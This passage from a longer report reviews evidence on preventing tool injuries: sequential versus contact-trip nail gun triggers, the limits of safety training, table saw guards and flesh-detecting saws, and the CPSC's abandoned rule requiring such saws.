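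In 2007, OSHA investigated the death of a 26-year-old carpenter after a fall that nobody saw. A nail about three inches long had gone through his brain stem. The investigator concluded that he had apparently fallen with his finger on the trigger of a nail gun. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2010) point out in *Continued progress in the prevention of nail gun injuries among apprentice carpenters* that the gun's contact-trip mechanism was working as designed. A sequential gun would have fired in the same fall only if he had pulled the trigger after the nose touched his skull.

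A sequential trigger does not prevent a nail from going through a board into the hand behind it, or from glancing off a knot. Those injuries depend on where people put their hands and what they nail, which training can cover.

The inventors of the sequential trigger applied for a patent in 1972, but manufacturers kept selling most guns with contact-trip triggers. In May 2003 a voluntary industry standard called for most of the larger framing guns to ship with sequential triggers. It didn't require anyone to use them, so a manufacturer could comply and still include a contact-trip trigger in the same box. The contractor who buys the guns usually chooses the trigger, rather than the carpenter who might get hurt.

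### The apprentice surveys

In the first half of 2005, Lipscomb, Dement and colleagues surveyed 772 apprentices at two union training schools, in St. Louis and southern Illinois, for *Nail Gun Injuries in Apprentice Carpenters* (2006). They visited classrooms one day a week with a short anonymous questionnaire, which more than 90 percent of the apprentices completed, with questions about injuries, training, and the hours a week they usually spent using each kind of nail gun. Forty-five percent had already been injured by a nail gun at least once.

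Employers' records would have missed most of these injuries. Some apprentices said it was normal to just pull the nail out, and some had wrapped the wound in duct tape. Where employers rewarded sites for a good safety record, coworkers pressed each other not to report injuries. When only injuries that led to medical care or lost work time were counted, the apprentices' rate was still nearly three times the researchers' earlier estimate from contractors' reports.

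The researchers compared triggers using the 529 apprentices who had estimated their hours with each type. They excluded injuries inflicted by a coworker, which left 125. Contact-trip guns caused 3.6 injuries per 10,000 hours of use, and sequential guns caused 1.6. After adjustment for experience and training, the rate ratio for contact-trip guns compared with sequential guns was 2.0 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3). The rate ratio for lack of training was higher, at 2.9 (1.9 to 4.4).

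Nobody can recall a year of tool use precisely, so the rates are rough. The ratio between triggers should be more reliable, since apprentices had no obvious reason to misremember one type more than the other. More careful contractors might also have bought the sequential guns, which would exaggerate the trigger's benefit. But careful contractors should have fewer accidents of every kind, whereas the trigger should mainly reduce accidental firing, and the injuries fit the second pattern. Among the apprentices' most recent injuries, accidental discharge was involved in 55 percent of those from contact-trip guns and 26 percent of those from sequential guns. Nails that went through the board accounted for 46 percent of the contact-trip injuries and 75 percent of the sequential ones.

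The training ratio is less reliable. Injured apprentices reported on the questionnaire whether their training had come before the injury, and one added that his foreman had instructed him immediately after it. Uninjured apprentices had no such cutoff, so someone who went untrained for half the year and then took a class may have counted as trained for the whole year. This would make training look more protective than it was. "Training" could also mean anything from a course at the school to advice from an uncle who was a carpenter.

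### Why the smaller ratio promised the larger gain

Lack of training had a higher rate ratio than use of a contact-trip trigger, but the researchers expected changing the trigger to prevent more injuries. This was because apprentices did 65 percent of their nailing with contact-trip guns, while untrained apprentices did only 18 percent of the nailing.

Contact-trip nail guns have twice the injury rate of sequential guns. If a crew uses contact-trip guns for 65 percent of its nailing hours and sequential guns for the rest, switching entirely to sequential triggers would prevent 39 percent of its injuries. Over a period in which sequential guns alone would cause 100 injuries, the crew would have 130 with contact-trip guns and 35 with sequential guns, or 165 in all, and the switch would prevent 65 of them.

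Epidemiologists call this share the population attributable fraction. If *p* is the proportion of hours with the hazard and *RR* is the rate ratio, it equals *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)). For the 2005 survey:

- contact-trip trigger: 0.65 × 1.0 / (1 + 0.65 × 1.0) = 0.65 / 1.65, or about 39 percent
- no training: 0.18 × 1.9 / (1 + 0.18 × 1.9) = 0.342 / 1.342, or about 25 percent

Lipscomb and colleagues published a wider gap, 46 percent against 24.5 percent, because they used the unadjusted ratios (2.3 and 2.8). The adjusted ratios are better because trigger type, training and experience overlap.

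The order of the two results is also less certain than the calculation makes it look. With the ends of each confidence interval in the formula, the range is 12 to 60 percent for the trigger and 14 to 38 percent for training. The trigger came out ahead in each of the next three years' surveys, which is more convincing than the 2005 figures alone.

The result also depends on how much of the nailing untrained workers do. Most of these union apprentices had received some instruction. If untrained workers did about 34 percent of the nailing with the same mix of guns, training would prevent as many injuries as the sequential trigger. Untrained workers may well do that much on many American building sites, since most house builders are not in a union and have no apprenticeship school. But training is also hardest to deliver on those sites, whereas a contractor can buy a sequential gun anywhere.

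### What happened as both spread

The schools had begun teaching nail gun safety in 2002, and local contractors were gradually buying more sequential guns. A randomized trial was impractical because contractors chose the guns and apprentices often moved between employers, so the researchers repeated the survey each year. By 2008 the injury rate per hour of tool use had fallen by 55 percent. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, the systematic review mentioned earlier, reports a drop of 43 percent, even though Lipscomb co-wrote it. The published rates support the 55 percent figure.

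| | 2005 | 2008 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the analysis | 125 | 18 | 84 |
| Injuries per 10,000 hours of tool use | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| – with contact-trip guns | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| – with sequential guns | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share of hours with contact-trip guns | 65% | 39% | 47% |
| Share of hours without training | 18% | 10% | 15% |

Lipscomb and colleagues credit the fall in injury rates to both early training and safer triggers, but those two changes probably don't explain all of it. If contact-trip guns double the injury rate, reducing their share of the hours from 65 to 39 percent should lower the overall rate by about 16 percent. Reducing the untrained share from 18 to 10 percent should lower it by about 11 percent. Together, these changes would lower it by roughly 25 percent, less than half of the recorded fall. Rates also fell by about half within each type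 of gun, which switching types can't explain.

Better training might account for some of the rest, since the figures record only whether apprentices were trained, not how well. *Prevention of Traumatic Nail Gun Injuries in Apprentice Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2008) reports that in the 2007 survey, apprentices with neither school training nor hands-on instruction had 3.7 injuries per 10,000 hours. The rate was about 2 for those with one of these and 1.3 for those with both. Firms that instruct beginners may be safer in other ways too, but one would expect a steady decline like this if training works.

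The housing slump must also have contributed to the decline in injuries. Apprentices in the 2008 survey had worked over 60 percent fewer hours on houses than those in 2005, and first-year carpenters did only 4 percent of the nailing, down from about 10 percent. Some of the decline may be due to chance, because there were only 18 injuries in 2008. The true decline could have been anywhere from about 28 to 73 percent.

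More serious injuries did not clearly decline. The rate of injuries for which apprentices sought medical care rose from 9.6 per 200,000 hours of work in 2005 to 16.6 in 2008. Lipscomb and colleagues plausibly attribute the increase to instructors who urged apprentices to see a doctor. Injuries that made someone miss work after the day of the accident are a better guide, and their rate barely changed, from 4.5 in 2006 to 4.3 in 2008. The 2008 rate is based on about six injuries, too few to show a trend.

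A follow-up from 2010 to 2013 confirmed the difference between triggers with more cases. *Musculoskeletal Concerns Do Not Justify Failure to Use Safer Sequential Trigger* (Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson, 2015) reports an adjusted rate ratio of 1.7 (1.1 to 2.6) for contact-trip guns, based on 2,552 questionnaires. Training cut the injury rate by 40 percent, which means a lack of training had a rate ratio of about 1.7 as well. Although the two ratios are about equal, the attributable fraction comes to 25 percent for the trigger and 9 percent for lack of training, because contact-trip guns were still common and few apprentices were untrained.

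### Speed and strain

Contractors and carpenters worried that sequential guns would slow them down because they don't allow bump nailing. Lipscomb's team tested this under controlled conditions and found a difference in building time of less than 1 percent. Driving nails is only part of framing a house, so even a noticeably slower gun need not delay the job much. They add that if a regulation required sequential triggers, no firm could gain an advantage by using faster ones. NIOSH and OSHA recommended sequential triggers to contractors in 2011 but did not require them.

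The other objection was that pulling the trigger for every nail might strain the hand. In 1999 researchers in Washington State were concerned enough about "trigger finger", a painful catching of the tendon, to suggest leaving contact-trip guns to skilled users. The apprentice surveys included questions specifically about such problems. From 2005 to 2007 the problems were more common with contact-trip guns (0.41 per 10,000 hours) than with sequential ones (0.11). From 2010 to 2013 the rates were almost the same, 0.09 and 0.08.

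The later figures cover only six cases, so they can't show that the two triggers cause equal strain, but they do show that strain problems are rare. Even if the true rate for sequential guns were at the top of its confidence interval (0.23) and the rate for contact-trip guns at the bottom of its own (0.02), switching to sequential triggers would add about 0.2 strain problems per 10,000 hours and prevent about 0.7 sudden injuries. Tendon damage may last longer than a puncture wound, and apprentices are young, so older carpenters should be studied separately. Even so, the risk of strain is a weak reason to keep the contact-trip trigger.

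### Training and safeguards across many workplaces

Nail guns might be an unusually easy case for design, because a small change to the trigger removes a common cause of injury. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* covered a much wider range of settings, from hospitals to logging. It reviewed 100 studies, published up to 2015, of 120 safety measures, and rated 38 of the 120 evaluations as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low.

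The table gives the review's results for several kinds of measure, some pooled across studies and others from a single study. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer injuries with the measure than without it, and the brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Follow-up | Randomized trials | Other controlled studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures and other teaching | Up to 1 year | none | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
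| Group discussion and counseling | 1 to 3 years | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | none | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |
| Enforcement of safety laws | 1 to 3 years | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Engineered safeguards | Up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Measures for individuals and organizations combined | Up to 1 year | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |

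The reviewers concluded that engineered safeguards prevent more injuries than other approaches and that training alone should not be expected to lower injury rates. The non-randomized studies fit that conclusion well. At logging companies in West Virginia, replacing chainsaws with tree-cutting machines was associated with an odds ratio for injury of 0.27. A program for loggers in the same state, which combined eight hours of training for company representatives with safety visits, had an odds ratio of 1.00, meaning no difference in the odds of injury.

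There is much less randomized evidence for safeguards. The figure of 0.72 comes from one hospital trial of needles with a safety device, and its interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The same trial tested a one-hour interactive talk, which did slightly better (0.45, interval 0.15 to 1.31). A study of young workers who cut open boxes favored a safer cutter (0.51) over training (0.91), but neither result was statistically significant. The case for safeguards therefore rests mostly on large effects in weaker studies and on mechanisms that are easy to understand.

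Some efforts to change behavior also did well. A Swedish telephone company tried several on its drivers and compared each with a matched group. Nearly eight hours of practical training, including skid practice, cut accidents over two years (odds ratio 0.60). Small-group discussions among drivers did at least as well (0.53), but management had agreed to act on suggestions from the discussions, so that result may partly reflect changes in the company. Accidents rose after a safety campaign, though the increase could be due to chance. Unlike the school driving courses, none of these programs put additional new drivers on the road.

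According to the review, the weaker training programs were often meant to prevent every kind of accident at once. Nail gun lessons cover one tool and a few specific mistakes, which may be why they seem to have worked better than most.

### Better behavior without proof of fewer injuries

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomized trials, 22 in all. It found strong evidence that training changes what workers do, such as how they sit at a desk or whether they wear protective equipment, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, illnesses or symptoms.

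That doesn't show that training fails. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), an earlier summary of the same project, only five of the better trials measured health. Two of those counted injuries, one among supermarket workers and one among farmers. Two thirds of the training programs also consisted of a single session, usually of two hours or less.

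A real benefit could easily be too small for such trials to detect. Suppose goggles prevent 90 percent of eye injuries and a course raises the share of workers wearing them from 50 to 60 percent, a change an observer could confirm in an afternoon. If 100 workers would have been hurt without goggles, 55 are hurt before the course and 46 after it, a fall of 16 percent. But by the formula used earlier for power-saw injuries, a trial would need nearly 500 injuries across its two groups to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

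Earlier reviews that accepted weaker study designs were more favorable to training. Robson and colleagues describe one that covered 80 studies. About 20 of these had data on injuries or illness, and the results were mostly positive. The reviewers hesitated to credit the training because too much else could have changed. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers keep training workers but not expect large effects on health.

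### When the old tool stays within reach

Engineered safeguards can also fail to change what people do if workers or employers can bypass them. In the 2005 survey, five apprentices who had hurt themselves with sequential guns said they had been bump nailing at the time, which a sequential gun doesn't allow. Either they had misreported the trigger type or someone had altered the trigger. Sometimes this only requires fitting the other trigger that comes in the box.

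More often, people picked up a different gun. Between 2010 and 2013, three quarters of the apprentices who built houses had access to a sequential gun, but a little over a third said their employer required one. Sequential guns accounted for 53 percent of the nailing hours, down from 61 percent in 2008. Some contractors had carpenters use contact-trip guns to nail sheets of wood to the frame and sequential guns to nail the frame itself.

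Hospitals provide a clearer comparison. In two of the needle studies covered by *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, managers trained staff on safer devices and then removed the old ones. Needle injuries fell by 80 percent in one and 51 percent in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safer syringes but left the old ones available, and injuries fell by 22 percent. The hospitals differed in other ways, but the same problem arose with equipment for lifting patients. One medical center bought mobile lifts, but staff seldom used them and injuries did not fall.

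The reviewers' pooled figures support their preference for automatic safeguards less clearly than these hospital studies do. In studies that followed injuries over time, the odds ratio was 0.58 for automatic safeguards and 0.55 for user-dependent ones. The two estimates are nearly the same, though the second was not statistically significant. A user-dependent safeguard must fall further short when fewer people use it.

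Rules about use can close much of the gap if someone enforces them. A US standard requires workers to shut off and lock a machine's power before servicing it. One study found no drop in manufacturing deaths from machinery after the standard took effect, possibly because many firms didn't comply. A Norwegian metalworking employer had far more success with eye protection, which is at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. The employer made it compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. That kind of supervision would be harder for a contractor with framing crews of four or five people scattered across small building sites.

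## How flesh-detecting table saws work and what the injury data show

A guard on a table saw, like a sequential trigger on a nail gun, prevents injuries only if people use it. Saw makers have tried to make guards less annoying to use. Since 2004, some have also sold saws with active injury mitigation (AIM), which stops or retracts the blade when it detects a hand. Improved guards have been standard on new American saws since 2010, long enough to look for an effect in national injury figures. Too few people own AIM saws to look for an effect there, so the evidence for AIM comes mostly from laboratory tests and from the company that sells most AIM saws.

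### How hands reach the blade

Kickback is the best-known cause of blade-contact injuries. When the wood flies back, the hand pushing it can drop onto the blade or be carried into it with the wood. But many accidents happen without kickback. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule, describes operators who feed a small piece with their fingers too close, get distracted, catch a glove in the blade, or brush scraps off the table while the blade is still slowing down.

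In a special study of 2017 injuries, CPSC staff found that in about 57 percent of cases the blade had not pulled the victim's hand in. Nearly half of those victims were reaching for something or to do something, and 17 percent fed their own hand into the blade. The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the saw makers' trade group, told the agency that only 17 percent of the accidents its members heard about from 2007 to 2015 involved kickback. Those reports are not a representative sample, but they give little support to the common belief that a saw without kickback would be safe.

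Until 2007, American table saws came with what the CPSC calls a traditional guard. CPSC's *Table Saw Update* (2019) describes it as a hood over the blade, barbed pieces that dig into the wood if it starts to move backward, and a splitter. The splitter does the same job as a riving knife but does not move up and down with the blade. To cut a groove partway through a board, the operator had to take off the splitter, and the hood came off with it.

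The modular guard attaches to a riving knife instead. The knife rises and falls with the blade and never sticks up above it, so the operator can remove the hood to cut a groove and leave the knife in place. The industry's voluntary standard required this design from January 2010.

The hood still has to come off for some cuts. In a 2015 survey about modular guards, 28 percent of respondents said they sometimes worked without the guard, 17 percent said they often did, and 14 percent said they always did. CPSC (2016) called the modular guard a significant improvement over the old design, but it doesn't prevent all contact with the blade even when it is on. CPSC investigated five injuries on saws with the modular guard in use and found that three came from touching the blade.

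### Three ways to move a blade

The SawStop, the first AIM saw on the market, puts a small electrical signal on its blade. The human body can store electric charge, a property called capacitance, so when skin touches the blade, some of the charge flows into the body and the signal changes. Dry wood conducts too poorly to have this effect. The changed signal triggers a brake that jams a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops, and its momentum swings it down below the table.

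Bosch's REAXX saw also detected contact electrically, but it fired a small explosive charge to push the blade down instead of jamming the teeth. Bosch introduced it in 2016, and a patent dispute took it off the American market the next year.

The Felder Group, which makes large workshop machines, has a saw that detects a hand before it touches the blade. The saw creates an electric field around the blade and senses movement within it. Electromagnets hold the blade's mounting in place. When the system reverses their polarity, they repel each other and drive the blade down.

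| | What triggers it | What happens to the blade | Cut depth in CPSC tests at 1 meter per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SawStop jobsite saw | Skin touching the blade | A brake stops it and it drops | 1.5 to 2.8 mm |
| Bosch REAXX | Skin touching the blade | An explosive charge pushes it down | 1.8 to 2.5 mm |
| Felder | A body part coming near the blade | Electromagnets push it down | None reported |

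The CPSC's description of how fast the Felder system reacts relies on the company's marketing. In principle, early detection is an advantage. If the system responds when a hand is 10 mm away and moving at 1 meter per second, it has 10 milliseconds to move the blade before contact. But operators often have good reason to put their hands near the blade, so a sensor that reacts too early would keep interrupting ordinary work.

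All three designs put a sudden load on the machine. CPSC staff attached a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw and set it off with the blade at full speed. The blade stopped and the saw jumped about an inch, but nothing broke. The experiment showed that a light saw can survive the shock, though staff did not test whether it could detect a finger or retract its blade.

### Why the limit is 3.5 millimeters

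A finger moving at 1 meter per second travels 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds. In that time, about nine teeth of a 40-tooth blade turning 4,000 times a minute pass the finger. A system that took 10 milliseconds to clear the blade would let the finger travel 10 mm, more than halfway through most fingers.

In the CPSC's proposed performance standard, testers move a probe that stands in for a finger into the spinning blade at 1 meter per second, and the cut must be no deeper than 3.5 mm. The limit comes from *Table Saw Hazard Study on Finger Injuries Due to Blade Contact* (2015) by UL, the product-testing company that publishes the industry's voluntary standard. UL looked for the depth that separates simple cuts, which usually heal without complications, from complex ones, which may need surgery on nerves or arteries, and put it at 4 mm below the surface of the skin. The CPSC subtracted 0.5 mm for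 the outer layer of skin because its probe represents the flesh under that layer.

The CPSC tested the saws with a conductive rubber probe wired to a circuit that imitates the body's capacitance. Staff ran each saw eleven times with different electrical settings, and the cuts averaged 2.4 mm on the SawStop and 2.2 mm on the Bosch. Cuts on SawStop's smallest model also stayed under 3.5 mm. Bosch had warned that active injury mitigation might fail on building sites without properly grounded outlets, but disconnecting the ground on a SawStop made no difference.

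The cuts got deeper in direct relation to the probe's speed. If depth is proportional to speed, a saw that cuts 2.8 mm at 1 meter per second would cut 3.5 mm at 1.25 meters per second and 5.6 mm at 2. A hand can easily move that fast. In free fall, it reaches 1 meter per second after about 5 centimeters and 2 after about 20. The CPSC thinks hands rarely approach the blade faster than 0.368 meters per second, but it took that figure from a 2012 submission by Stephen Gass, a founder of SawStop. A hand that slips off a board during kickback could well move faster.

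PTI wanted tests at several speeds. The CPSC called them redundant because the relationship was linear, but it had measured that relationship on only one SawStop model. A saw that detects hands in a different way might perform well at 1 meter per second and much worse at 2, so PTI's request was reasonable.

The test is also strict because the blade has to be at its highest setting, where the CPSC measured the deepest cuts. Geometry probably explains much of the extra depth. The probe moves horizontally, 15 mm above the table. With a 10-inch blade fully raised, it approaches the blade's center at nearly 0.9 meters per second. With the blade only 25 mm above the table, the probe meets the teeth at a glancing angle and approaches the center at about 0.4 meters per second. Woodworkers usually set the blade just above the board, so a hand sliding forward should get a shallower cut than the probe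 does, but this doesn't apply to a hand that falls from above.

### How many people get hurt

The special study estimated that emergency rooms treated 26,500 blade-contact injuries in 2017, 96 percent of them to fingers. Hospitals recorded them as 16,100 lacerations, 5,500 fractures, 2,800 amputations and smaller numbers of other injuries. When CPSC experts reviewed the injuries case by case, they raised the estimate of amputations to 3,500 and reclassified 4,000 of the lacerations as severe. "Laceration" on a hospital form can mean anything from a nick to a wound that needs several operations. An estimated 22,700 more injuries, based on a statistical model, were treated elsewhere, mostly in doctors' offices.

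The CPSC's routine estimates for the same year are higher, at 31,300 injuries and 4,800 amputations. Both sets of figures come from a sample of hospitals, but the routine count is based on brief hospital records. It can therefore include injuries that didn't involve the blade and leave out table saw injuries if a clerk recorded the tool only as a "power saw".

The routine estimates are more useful for tracking changes over time. They went from 30,100 injuries in 2010 to 30,000 in 2021, with no statistically significant trend (p = 0.44). Amputations did not fall significantly either. Over the same years, saws with modular guards replaced a large part of the older stock.

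Injuries seem to have been somewhat higher before 2010, with estimates averaging about 34,000 a year for 2004 to 2009 and 30,300 for 2010 to 2018. But most of that drop had already happened by 2010, when few saws had the new guard, and the estimates then stayed level as the guard became more common. The housing slump, which reduced carpentry work, is a more likely cause than the guard.

The new guards could have prevented some injuries even though the trend is flat. The CPSC estimated that 57 percent of saws had them in 2017. If the guards reduced the risk by 20 percent, total injuries would have fallen by about 11 percent, or 3,400 a year, by then. Each year's injury estimate has a margin of error of more than 5,000 either way, so a drop of that size could easily go unnoticed, but a much larger one could not.

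### The study that found a sevenfold difference

But the special study found a much larger benefit. Saws made with traditional guards had about seven times as many injuries per saw as those made with modular guards.

| 2017 special study | Traditional guard | Modular guard |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated injuries | 17,800 | 3,200 |
| Estimated saws in use | 2.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Injuries per 10,000 saws | 60.8 | 8.2 |
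| Investigated cases with the guard not in use | 91 of 102 | 22 of 25 |

PTI argued that the study confirmed that the voluntary standard had succeeded, and that better estimates of the number of saws would show an even greater benefit. Pittle (2019), writing with Consumer Reports and other consumer groups, called the finding impossible in *Comments to the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. If 57 percent of saws had one seventh of the old risk, injuries in 2017 should have been about 16,000 lower than in 2010, when few saws had the new guard. The total number of table-saw injuries was 32,669 in 2010 and 32,804 in 2017. Even if 15 percent of saws had modular guards by 2010, injuries should still have fallen by about 40 percent.

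CPSC staff said in 2019 that they could not explain the conflict. They later pointed out that the study covered only one year, that investigators could not identify the guard type in about a fifth of the injuries, and that people who bought newer saws might have been more careful to begin with.

Neither chance nor the unidentified guards can explain the whole gap. With 102 cases in one group and 25 in the other, the formula from the power-saw example gives an interval of roughly 4.6 to 11 for the ratio, though accounting for the sampling of hospitals would widen it. Even if every unidentified guard had been modular, the ratio would be nearly 3.

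The figures on guard removal are strong evidence that the guard did not cause most of the difference. About 89 percent of the injured users in each group had been working without it, so injuries were about seven times rarer on the newer saws even when the guard was off and could not protect the user. The riving knife would usually still be in place, but it mainly prevents kickback, which seems to cause a minority of injuries. Owners of newer saws might have removed the guard far less often, but then they would have spent more time cutting with it on, and injuries with the guard on were about seven times rarer too. To explain the difference, the new guard would have to be both used much more often and much more protective, which is hard to reconcile with the survey of people who work without it.

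PTI's own accident reports are also evidence against the ratio. Of the 299 accidents it analyzed from 2007 to 2015, 35 percent involved saws with modular guards, and more than half of those users had removed the guard. On average, perhaps a quarter of the saws in use over that period had modular guards. If the ratio were right and these saws carried one seventh of the risk, they should have accounted for about 5 percent of the accidents. Owners may be more likely to report accidents on new saws to the maker, but that bias would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

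The most likely explanation is that different people own the newer saws or use them differently. If careful woodworkers replaced their saws first, the injury rate would have fallen for new saws and risen for old ones without changing the national total. Many newer saws are also cheap portable models, and one bought to build a deck and then left in the garage still counts as a saw in use. The CPSC divided injuries by the number of saws because it had no good figures on hours of cutting. In 2019 its staff proposed surveying injured and uninjured users at the same time, which would have cost at least $1 million, but the 2023 proposal still had no good figures on hours. The modular guard may well prevent some injuries, but the sevenfold ratio is not a credible measure of how many.

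### Seven thousand activations

The most striking evidence for AIM comes from SawStop, which told the CPSC that its system had activated more than 7,000 times without a severe injury. In the special study, about 11 percent of emergency-treated blade injuries were amputations, so 7,000 such injuries on ordinary saws would have included around 750 amputations. Some of SawStop's activations may have been false alarms or touches too light to need treatment on any saw. But even if only one in ten would otherwise have sent someone to an emergency room, that would still mean about 75 amputations. SawStop's record and the CPSC's own measurements of cut depth make it very likely that AIM prevents most amputations when it activates.

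The record is much weaker evidence of how many injuries an owner avoids. A list of activations leaves out every accident in which the system failed to activate or the operator had switched it off, and it doesn't show how many hours people used the saws. SawStop also had a strong interest in the result, since it had petitioned for a federal rule that would create demand for its patents. Even the claim of no severe injuries may be slightly too strong, because elsewhere in the 2023 proposal the CPSC wrote that AIM prevented serious injury "in almost all instances". A fair test would compare injuries per hour of use on AIM and ordinary saws in similar workshops.

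For its cost estimates, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission assumed that active injury mitigation (AIM) would reduce the monetary value of harm from blade contact by 90 percent. AIM cannot prevent all of the remaining harm, because some injuries happen when the saw is off. In one survey, the motor was not running in 5.5 percent of table-saw injuries, such as cuts while changing the blade. A hand that hits the blade very fast can still be cut deeply enough to lose part of a finger's nerve supply, though that is less severe than losing the finger. AIM also does not prevent kickback, which can throw a board into the operator's face or stomach.

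AIM seems very unlikely to make users so careless that they lose its whole benefit. Some woodworkers told the agency that it would make people careless, as it may have done at the Ohio company that left the guards off its flesh-detecting saws. But if AIM prevents nine in ten severe injuries from blade contact, users would have to touch the blade ten times as often to cancel that protection, and they have good reason to avoid even a shallow cut. Carelessness about kickback is a more realistic worry, because an owner might trust AIM enough to remove the anti-kickback device, and AIM does not protect against flying wood.

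### False activations and the bypass setting

Electrical detection reacts to any good conductor, so aluminum or wood that is wet enough can set it off. On a SawStop, a false activation stops the job, uses up the brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade. AIM saws therefore have a bypass setting that turns the system off when cutting these materials.

Many people who commented on the rule expected owners to disable AIM permanently to avoid these interruptions. The CPSC replied that most would have little reason to, because AIM does not interfere with normal cutting. That is probably right for a cabinetmaker who works with dry boards, since AIM, unlike a hood, doesn't hide the line of the cut or catch on the wood. A carpenter who cuts wet lumber outdoors has more reason to switch it off, and may do so for whole days at a time.

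When an operator bypasses SawStop's safety system, it turns back on the next time the saw is restarted. This limits the common mistake of cutting a piece of aluminum with the system off and forgetting to turn it back on for the next board.

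## The fight over requiring flesh detection, 2003 to 2026

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, built the first SawStop prototype in 1999. According to Adler, he tested it on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a Band-Aid. Gass spent the next few years trying to license the system to saw makers but reached no agreement. In April 2003 he and his partners asked the CPSC to require similar protection on every table saw. The agency proposed a rule in 2017, revised it in 2023, and withdrew it in 2025.

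### From petition to withdrawal

The petition asked for saws that would cut no deeper than an eighth of an inch into a hand approaching at one foot per second. SawStop began making its own saws in November 2004, but the CPSC did not start work on a rule until October 2011. Adler, a commissioner who supported the rule, attributed some of the delay to changes in the agency's membership and the loss of a quorum.

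The 2011 notice drew about 1,600 public comments. Mohorovic (2017), in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission’s Proposed Mandatory Rule*, reported that 92 percent opposed a mandatory standard. The commenters weren't a representative sample of saw users, because people who expected to pay more for a saw had more reason to write in than people who didn't yet know they would lose a finger.

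Industry could have made the rule unnecessary by adopting a voluntary standard. UL spent almost five years working on a test for flesh-detecting saws and held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding the requirement. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but both failed. Adler wrote that industry participants had voted overwhelmingly against them. Bills in state legislatures stalled too.

In April 2017 the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose the 3.5 mm limit. The special study of that year's injuries then raised doubts about the benefits, and the agency did not publish a revised proposal until November 2023, after a 3–1 vote. The revised proposal would have given makers three years to comply. Commissioner Rich Trumka Jr., whose statement is attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), wanted a much shorter period, perhaps as little as 30 days.

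The commission formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives no reason except that the commission no longer intended to issue a final rule. The same notice withdrew proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. Any further attempt would have to begin with a new proposal. States remain free to set their own rules. A federal standard would have overridden most state rules that differed from it.

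### The case for letting buyers choose

Mohorovic, who voted against the 2017 proposal, did not dispute that the injuries were severe or that the technology worked. He argued that the law lets the CPSC act only against "unreasonable" risks, and that people who know a danger and accept it are taking a reasonable one. He took his test from David Pittle, one of the agency's first commissioners, who had called a risk reasonable if the consumer:

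- knows that the product carries the risk;
- understands how likely an injury is;
- understands how severe it could be;
- has received advice on how to cope with the risk;
- cannot get the same benefits more safely at the same or lower cost;
- would not pay more to reduce the danger;
- voluntarily accepts the risk to get the product's benefits.

Mohorovic thought table saws met all seven conditions. Few household products have a more obvious hazard than a spinning blade, and the saws come with guards, warnings and instructions. Anyone who wanted flesh detection could already buy it, yet most people chose cheaper saws. Agency staff expected the rule to raise the price of the cheapest models from about $150 to $300 or more. By 2023 they expected $400 or more.

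He also warned that some people who could no longer afford a table saw would build their own by mounting a circular saw upside down under a board, as many online videos show. Such a saw has no guard and may be unstable. Other substitutes need not be dangerous, however. Trumka had given up his own table saw after several close calls, and made long cuts with a circular saw and homemade guides instead.

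Two of the seven conditions are doubtful. On the likelihood of injury, Mohorovic wrote that any reasonable person knows that touching the blade will injure them. But a buyer also needs to know how likely someone is to touch it. The CPSC estimated 559 medically treated injuries a year for every 100,000 bench saws, the small portable type that makes up most sales. Few buyers are likely to know that this amounts to about one injury for every 18 saws over a ten-year life.

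Buyers' unwillingness to pay for flesh detection is also hard to judge from SawStop's small market share. According to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, SawStop's portable saw for professionals cost $1,300 to $1,600, while comparable saws cost $400 to $650. SawStop estimated in 2012 that the extra parts cost about $58 a saw, and later predicted that a rule would add no more than $150 to the price of a bench saw. Nobody offered buyers a basic saw with flesh detection for $150 extra. Many might still have refused it, since the extra $150 would have doubled the price of the cheapest saws.

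The Small Business Administration's chief counsel for advocacy suggested, as a compromise, letting a maker go on selling ordinary saws if it also sold a model with flesh detection. This would have kept cheap saws available and given buyers more than one brand of safer saw. The CPSC objected that this approach would address only some of the injuries and be harder to enforce.

### The case for a mandate

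Adler replied that knowing a blade can cut you is "about as useful as knowing that a plane can fall from the sky". People tend to underestimate risks they think they control, such as driving, and many table saw users don't realize how suddenly kickback can pull a hand into the blade. Even those who know this get tired or distracted.

One of Adler's examples was Josh Ward, a high school student who was helping his woodshop teacher when a board caught and dragged his hand into the blade. By all accounts he was following his training. He lost two fingers and half the function of the others, and his treatment had cost $350,000 by 2017. The case also shows a limit of the consumer-choice argument, since students do not choose which saw their school buys, and employees and family members often have no say either.

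Adler also argued that a reasonable risk can become unreasonable when a safer design appears. People once accepted refrigerators that children could not open from inside and cribs with slats far enough apart to strangle a baby. Ford's 1956 advertising campaign for seat belts and padded dashboards failed, but buyers' lack of interest in safety does not prove that they are better off without it.

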